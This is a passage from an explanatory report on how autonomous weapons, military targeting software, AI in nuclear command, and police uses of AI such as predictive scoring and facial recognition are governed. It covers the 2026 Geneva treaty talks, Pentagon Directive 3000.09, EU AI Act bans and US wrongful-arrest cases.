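In the last days of the talks, the order of the words also became an issue. In an automatic transcript, which is weak evidence of the exact text, the Turkish delegate and the chair both spoke of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a state could argue that a weapon's own software provides the control.

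### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, to endorse its text and decide what to do next. By then, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its parties but far from consensus.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the Guardian. On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

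*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, but a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening states had put the main parts of that proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

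At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and within two hours the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates in the corridors said that the Russian team claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text during the week, though most of the objections he describes from the last night came from Russia.

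The conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

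The mandate leaves both the content and the legal form of the instrument open. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. The two tiers therefore remain possible, and supporters can try again to add a ban on targeting people and to restore the deleted paragraphs. But Russia, the United States or any other party can block each of these steps, and can do so again when the group reports in 2028. The main change from the previous mandate is that the group must now work on an instrument, rather than produce only elements of one.

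### A treaty without consensus

States that want stricter rules could negotiate them elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and gives no government a veto. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Support has been roughly stable. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) noted that 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and the group counted 156 in 2025.

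Fewer states would probably join a strict treaty than voted for these resolutions. The resolutions are not binding, and "an instrument" need not be a treaty. By September 2026, fewer than half as many governments had declared support for negotiating binding rules as had voted for the resolutions.

The willing states could seek a negotiating mandate from the Assembly or meet by themselves, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then adopt rules, including the ban on targeting people that the CCW drafts lack, even if a few states objected. Løvold concludes that they now have no other choice. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

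The strongest argument for keeping negotiations in the CCW is that Russia and the United States take part in it, while they would almost certainly reject a treaty written without them. Their participation is a limited advantage, however, because a CCW protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. The two governments could spend years weakening the text and then stay out. A separate treaty would not restrain them directly either, but its members could refuse to sell them components for prohibited weapons or to let them operate such weapons from the members' territory.

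## National military rules: weapons, targeting software and nuclear launch

Even without a new treaty, armies must follow the general law of war and their own government's orders. The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with the current text in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 study of meaningful human control, presented the new version to reporters as a Pentagon official. According to Breaking Defense, he called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

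### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Directive's third category covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Directive still classes these weapons as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous under the Directive depends partly on how it is used. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only targets an operator chose. A unit could turn such a missile into an autonomous weapon by firing it without those tactics. The Directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless they have obtained that approval.

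Most autonomous weapons need that approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the forces receive it, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in that group. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon's design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

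The table applies these rules to some of the earlier examples and a few new ones.

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that the operator has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship against equipment |
| Drone that searches a valley for launchers while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
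| Munition that searches for six hours without a radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Device that jams enemy drones by itself and destroys nothing | Autonomous | No, because its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Headquarters software that ranks people as possible targets | Not a weapon system | Outside the Directive |

Supervised missile defences are exempt more because they are common than because they have proved safe. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were weapons of roughly this kind.

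Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones, must go through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. After the first round of operational testing, the department collects data from the weapon and tests further changes, so that an update doesn't weaken a safety feature. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that would call for new tests. This monitoring would matter for the recognition software in the earlier example, which failed in every drone when dust changed how vehicles looked.

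The Directive calls on developers to "minimize" failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

The Directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Horowitz said it also excludes the science and technology phase, when laboratories build and test early versions. Many advanced weapons were in that phase when he spoke.

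### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It permits autonomous weapons and sets out how they can be approved. A person does not have to approve each strike, because a weapon that waited for approval would not be autonomous under the Directive's definition. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding to launch a munition, choosing its search area and considering what it is likely to find there. How much judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the Directive sets no minimum.

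Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Directive an inadequate response to the risks. By contrast, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomed the prospect of a light revision. It argued that the existing policy recognised weapons already in wide use, such as missile defences, and allowed new ones if they cleared "a high procedural and technical bar".

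The department decides for itself whether a weapon meets the Directive's requirements, which look strict on paper. The Directive gives outsiders no part in the review, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The order to revise the Directive

President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and required a review every year afterwards.

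The memorandum argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", while competitors used autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced commercial models available without delay. A yearly review makes sense even if one disagrees with the rest of the memorandum. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds said a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

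The memorandum still requires testing, and AI systems must still be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This describes a person on the loop, so a weapon could meet the definition without anyone approving its targets.

The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that it places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Commanders can supervise strictly, but they also have an interest in the weapon working.

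The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and the contents of any revision are unknown.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried update would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and so lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States fights from bases in other countries, and Gallego argued that a host government might close its bases or airspace if an accident killed its citizens. He added that an enemy who knew this could try to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an accident. He asked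 whether the department had assessed that risk, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff worked on preventing civilian harm.

He told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill also makes it easier to go to war, which is the argument that people's ability to refuse is a check on power. About a week after he sent the letter, Hegseth's office had not replied.

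Defense Department Directive 3000.09 provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action. A department official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the Directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The second claim is wrong on the usual meaning of "in the loop". It would be true if launching the weapon counted, but then nearly every weapon would have a human in the loop.

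Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong incentive to avoid weapons that kill their own soldiers, but this incentive gives less protection to civilians in another country.

Evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance is mixed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had at least begun to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles,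 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that promotes the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, so the audit does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

The department is also building the organisation that will use such weapons. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation.

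### What Congress might write into law

A statute would be harder to change than a directive. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human has authorised it, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first prohibition would go well beyond Directive 3000.09, though its effect would depend on whether authorising a mission counted as authorising each death in it.

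The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a milder approach in its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and repeats the requirement of appropriate levels of human judgment. But it spells out more of what a system needs:

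- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The text would also turn the Directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The records could make the biggest practical difference, because after a wrongful strike an investigator could see what the software had recommended and on what evidence, instead of relying on the operator's memory. However, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the systems work, and the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

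According to NOTUS, the bill would also require appropriate levels of human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks. This would extend the bill beyond weapons to software that helps staff choose targets, but the bill does not specify what that judgment consists of.

None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, reported that the House had passed its defence bill in July by 216 to 212. The Senate committee had approved its version 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed and the Senate had not returned to the bill. Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary Pentagon funding runs out on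 11 December, and there is no sign that a final bill passed in the first days of that month.

If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire and the committees start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. His provisions would have a good chance of returning, though President Trump could veto a bill that contains them.

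### Software that proposes targets

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, including a drone whose software finds a vehicle and draws the operator's attention to it. It doesn't apply to software at headquarters that puts a man's name on a list, because neither the list nor the computer is a weapon. That software may still decide who dies, if an officer approves the name and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb on the man's house. The UN draft rules have the same gap, since they define autonomous weapons by what the weapon does without an operator.

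The best-known example is Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The report said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

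The Israeli army denied this account, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful.

The army confirmed in its statement that a database existed and that analysts consulted it. The 20 seconds, the number of names and the error rate come from anonymous testimony, which outsiders cannot check against the army's records. The six officers were in a position to know, and six accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the officers may have seen only part of the process. The army's denial is also inconclusive, because a database that ranks people can work as a recommendation system whatever the army calls it.

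If the officers were right, the review had little value. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch the error if the software had marked a woman, but would miss every man it had wrongly marked. The share of errors caught (c in the earlier formula) would be close to zero, and spending an extra minute on the same check would not raise it.

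The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets is moving towards a larger role for software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a non-public version, approved in April 2026, that Bloomberg's reporters read. The doctrine contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

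The chapter concerns the future and is not evidence that American forces have already stopped approving targets. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true, but the Pentagon could make the same statement if its staff approved nearly every target the software proposed.

Less is certain about the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab. NOTUS writes that American forces hit the school by mistake because it was labelled as a military site, reportedly in outdated data. It also repeats reports that Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

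Neither NOTUS nor Bloomberg reports that AI selected the school. People have struck the wrong building many times because of old maps, without using software. But if the label was out of date, a reviewer who saw only that label would probably have approved the target, however much time he had. The 1,000 attacks average one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how carefully anyone examined them, because many officers work at once and staff may have prepared the targets months earlier.

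The law of war still requires attackers in all these strikes to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Whether a 20-second check satisfies that duty depends on what else the officer could have checked and how urgent the attack was, and armies rarely disclose either. A rule for targeting software could require each file to contain evidence from a source the software did not use, and require armies to record who reviewed the file and for how long.

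### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more about keeping nuclear launch under human control than about reserving any other decision for people. Nobody can undo a launch, an error could kill millions, and even governments that reject limits on other weapons have little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

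These are political statements. The Lima statement did not define human control or provide for inspections. Inspectors would struggle to verify it anyway, because no nuclear power would open its command system to a rival.

American law goes a little further. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it attaches no penalty. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

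An earlier executive rule, the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security, covered more. Issued alongside a memorandum known as NSM-25, it forbade agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. NSPM-11 also ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, which may contain a similar rule. If it does not, the information a president receives before deciding would lose the protection that the word "informing" gave it.

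In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Most states that voted supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that the largest nuclear powers prefer their own promises to an international process even on this issue. The votes do not mean that either country wants machines to launch missiles.

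All these commitments concern the decision to launch, and none specifies what AI may do beforehand. Software could judge whether a signal is an incoming missile, predict what an enemy will do next, or recommend a response. In 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls the American nuclear arsenal, said he wanted AI to support nuclear decisions but people to make them. The Senate bill also leaves out the ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

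Early warning is probably the most dangerous of these gaps. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He had been trained to expect a real attack to involve far more than five, and ground radar showed no missiles.

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days there would be about ten real attacks and a hundred false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. A president who had heard that the system was 99.99% accurate might easily conclude that an attack was almost certainly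 real, and might have less than ten minutes to respond.

AI could also reduce this danger. Software that quickly compared satellite, radar and other data might identify a false alarm before it reached the president, or give him several more minutes to think. But if the same model read all the sensors and summarised them, the radar operator would no longer provide an independent check like the one that helped Petrov. A president who ordered a launch based on that summary would satisfy all of these commitments, because a human would have made the decision.

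## Forbidden and conditional uses in policing

A police officer deciding whether to arrest someone usually has more time than a president facing a missile warning, and a court can review the arrest afterwards. The European Union has the most detailed statute on how police may use AI. In the United States, most rules come from the Constitution, state laws and lawsuit settlements.

### Predicting who will offend

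Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Point (1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, forbids selling or using a system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42* cites the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done. The recital's examples of unacceptable grounds include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

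Police could not legally use software to score every man in a district on his address, debts and family size, then visit those with the highest scores. But if a witness had seen one man's car outside a burgled house, police could use software to help assess his involvement, because they would already have an objective, verifiable fact linking him to the crime. The recital also leaves customs officers free to use software to predict where smugglers have hidden drugs.

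The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses how much the word "solely" limits the ban. A police force might argue that its score falls outside the ban because it includes an old arrest, even if address and debts determine most of the result. The article sets no minimum weight for the other facts.

Software that forecasts where crime will happen, rather than who will commit it, also seems to fall outside the ban. Santa Cruz, California, went further in 2020 and barred its police from using either kind of software without the city council's approval. The evidence on forecasting places is mixed. In a Los Angeles field trial published by Mohler and colleagues in 2015, patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold the software. The Markup,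 a news organisation, later checked 23,631 of that company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime.

### Live face recognition in public

Point (1)(h) of Article 5 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. In practice this usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of mobile cameras that police install in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

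- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in the Act's Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A police force may use the technology under these exceptions only if its member state has passed a law that permits it. Member states may set stricter limits or permit no use at all. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

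Each use then needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Suppose police expect a murder suspect to pass through a railway station this weekend. They would have to show that scanning faces was necessary and proportionate, and limit it to the station, the weekend and the suspect. In an emergency they could start at once, but would have to request authorisation within 24 hours. If authorisation was refused, they would have to stop immediately and delete the data and results, although by then the cameras might have scanned everyone who used the station for a day.

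If the system raises an alert, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output". Officers therefore could not arrest the man just because the software had recognised him. They could presumably approach him and ask for identification, but it is less clear whether they could detain him while they checked it.

*AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a post on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act still allows broad use of these systems. The ban covers only live identification, which supports this view. If police record the crowd and search the footage later, Article 26(10) applies instead. That provision, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. It also forbids adverse decisions based solely on the output and requires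 police to record each use in the case file. Police do not need prior authorisation to identify a suspect for the first time from facts linked to the crime. The hypothetical face match, which starts with a still from a shop's camera, would therefore probably not need a judge's approval.

### Two reviewers and the right to a human

The two-person check in Article 14(5), which will apply from December 2027, is weaker than it sounds, even where police are not exempt. According to the recital that explains it, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the operator who ran the search may be one of the two reviewers, and an automatic log entry may be enough to record each verification.

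Both reviewers also look at a face that the software chose because it resembles the suspect's. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, only 16% of false matches would get past both. If the same resemblance fools them both, the figure could be close to 40%. A second reviewer would add more by checking something else, such as where the matched man was that day.

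An older law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers automated decisions by police in general. Its Article 11, set out in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. A state may make exceptions by law, but must then give the person at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 also requires further safeguards for decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometric identifiers, and it forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on those grounds. It probably matters little for arrests, since an officer makes them and can say the decision was his. The AI Act's rules on face recognition are stricter because they do not let national law authorise an adverse decision based on the system's output alone.

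### A match as a lead

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest: enough facts for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. Under many police policies, a face recognition match is an "investigative lead", which officers may follow up but not treat as an identification. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told ABC News (*Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*) that after getting a lead, police can "go out and do old-fashioned police work".

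Several states, including Washington and Maryland, forbid police to treat a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law also limits searches to listed crimes. The United States has no federal law like the EU's ban on live facial scanning. In New Orleans, police received real-time alerts from a private camera network for two years, and the technology contributed to dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

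Officers often disregard the principle. Fortune (2025) cites a January 2025 Washington Post report that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without other evidence. In most cases police had not checked basic facts such as alibis. The practice therefore extended beyond a few careless departments. Estimating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest would also require the number of searches and of correct arrests.

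Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken facial recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026). The true number is probably higher. An ACLU lawyer told the same outlet that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, which can keep defendants from learning of a match and challenging it.

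### How a match contaminates a witness

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false match. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how one error came to look like two pieces of evidence:

1. Someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit in 2018, and police took a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video.
2. The Michigan State Police ran the still through face recognition software, which returned an expired driving licence photo of Williams. He had been nowhere near the shop.
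3. Detroit police put his picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor. She had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor footage.
4. She picked Williams.
5. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out information that would have warned the magistrate that both the match and the lineup were unreliable.

Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

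Even a witness who remembered the thief perfectly might have made the same mistake. Lineups normally contain one suspect and several "fillers", people whom police know to be innocent and who fit the witness's general description. If software has chosen the suspect from millions of photos because he looks like the thief, he will probably resemble the thief more than any filler does, and the witness may pick him for that reason. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a lineup "rigged" and blames the procedure for every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

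Suppose, with invented figures, that a match has a 30% chance of being right, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 90% of the time. If the suspect is innocent, a witness guessing from a lineup of six picks him one time in six. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt from 30% to about 70%. But if the innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that witnesses pick him 80% of the time, an identification raises it only to about 33%, so the detective learns almost nothing from what looks like a second piece of evidence.

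### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The city had already adopted a policy of treating matches only as leads, but Metro Times reports that wrongful arrests continued under that policy.

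The settlement therefore regulates what police do after a match. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) requires "additional independent reliable evidence" for an arrest, and a match plus a lineup identification is not enough. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match connects the suspect to the crime. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, which would have excluded the contractor. The officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is and must show them one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face recognition search.

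Police may now run face recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so they could not run one for a watch thief. The rules also forbid them to use face recognition on live or recorded video, though they may search with a still taken from a recording.

Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve in writing before an arrest or warrant request. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggested that more signatures may achieve little by themselves. The requirement to find other evidence seems more useful because it gives those five people something to check besides the resemblance. Each lead report must also include a warning that any result will be false if the culprit's photo isn't in the database.

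The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match made between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The settlement binds only Detroit, and the court can enforce it until June 2028.

### Cases since Detroit

Two police departments responded differently to the same face recognition match in 2025. Angela Lipps's lawsuit alleges that police in Fargo, North Dakota, identified her as a bank thief by running the photo from a fraudulent identity card through Clearview AI's software. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, according to Attack of the Fanboy, but a Fargo detective obtained a warrant. Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail.

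The suit claims that bank and travel records would have cleared her, and that she has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage did not have. In March 2026, Fargo acknowledged errors in the investigation. North Dakota's policy already prohibited officers from relying only on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

A casino in Reno, Nevada, told police in 2023 that its software had recognised Jason Killinger as a man it had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photo. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected a conspiracy involving the state's motor vehicle department and arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest had required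 corroboration and that there was none. His reasoning is an example of automation bias, since he explained away documents that were better evidence than the software's match.

In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud based only on a face recognition match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. Other courts need not follow the ruling, and the facts remain unproven. But the ruling gives officers a personal reason to look for other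 evidence, which an unenforced departmental policy may not.

### Live scanning in Britain

British police scan crowds far more freely than the AI Act would allow. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the leading case in England and Wales, *Bridges*, after South Wales Police used live face recognition on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully.

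The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy lacked a proper legal basis. Its data protection assessment was defective, and the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although its equality duty required it to. An officer had to compare the faces before anyone stopped a passer-by, but the judges held that this check did not satisfy the duty, partly because people also make mistakes in identification.

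Under the ruling, police could keep using the technology if they wrote clearer policies and examined their software. The court rejected the argument that the force's use had been disproportionate. When the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, no Act of Parliament dealt specifically with police face recognition, and forces relied on their general powers together with human rights, equality and data protection law. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced an increase from 10 to 50 camera vans.

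The strongest results in favour of live facial recognition come from London's Metropolitan Police. It reported scanning about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false, or about one per 310,000 faces. These figures suggest that a well-run system rarely flags the wrong person. Finding that many wanted people by patrolling would take a great deal of police time.

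Critics can note that, by the same figures, police scanned about 3,200 people for each arrest, and almost none of those people were wanted. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias. The figures also don't count wanted people whom the cameras missed, or show how many of the arrests police would soon have made anyway.

London's low error rate does not apply to searches of stored photos. A live system can give no alert when nobody on a short watchlist walks past, but software searching a large database may list candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use for such searches and, in results published in December 2025, found that at one setting the software returned false matches for 5.5% of Black people, 4% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people.

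### Police reports drafted by AI

Some American police officers now use a language model to draft their reports from body-camera audio. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Adams and colleagues found that one such product did not speed up report writing by police in Manchester, New Hampshire, although saving time is the main attraction of these tools.

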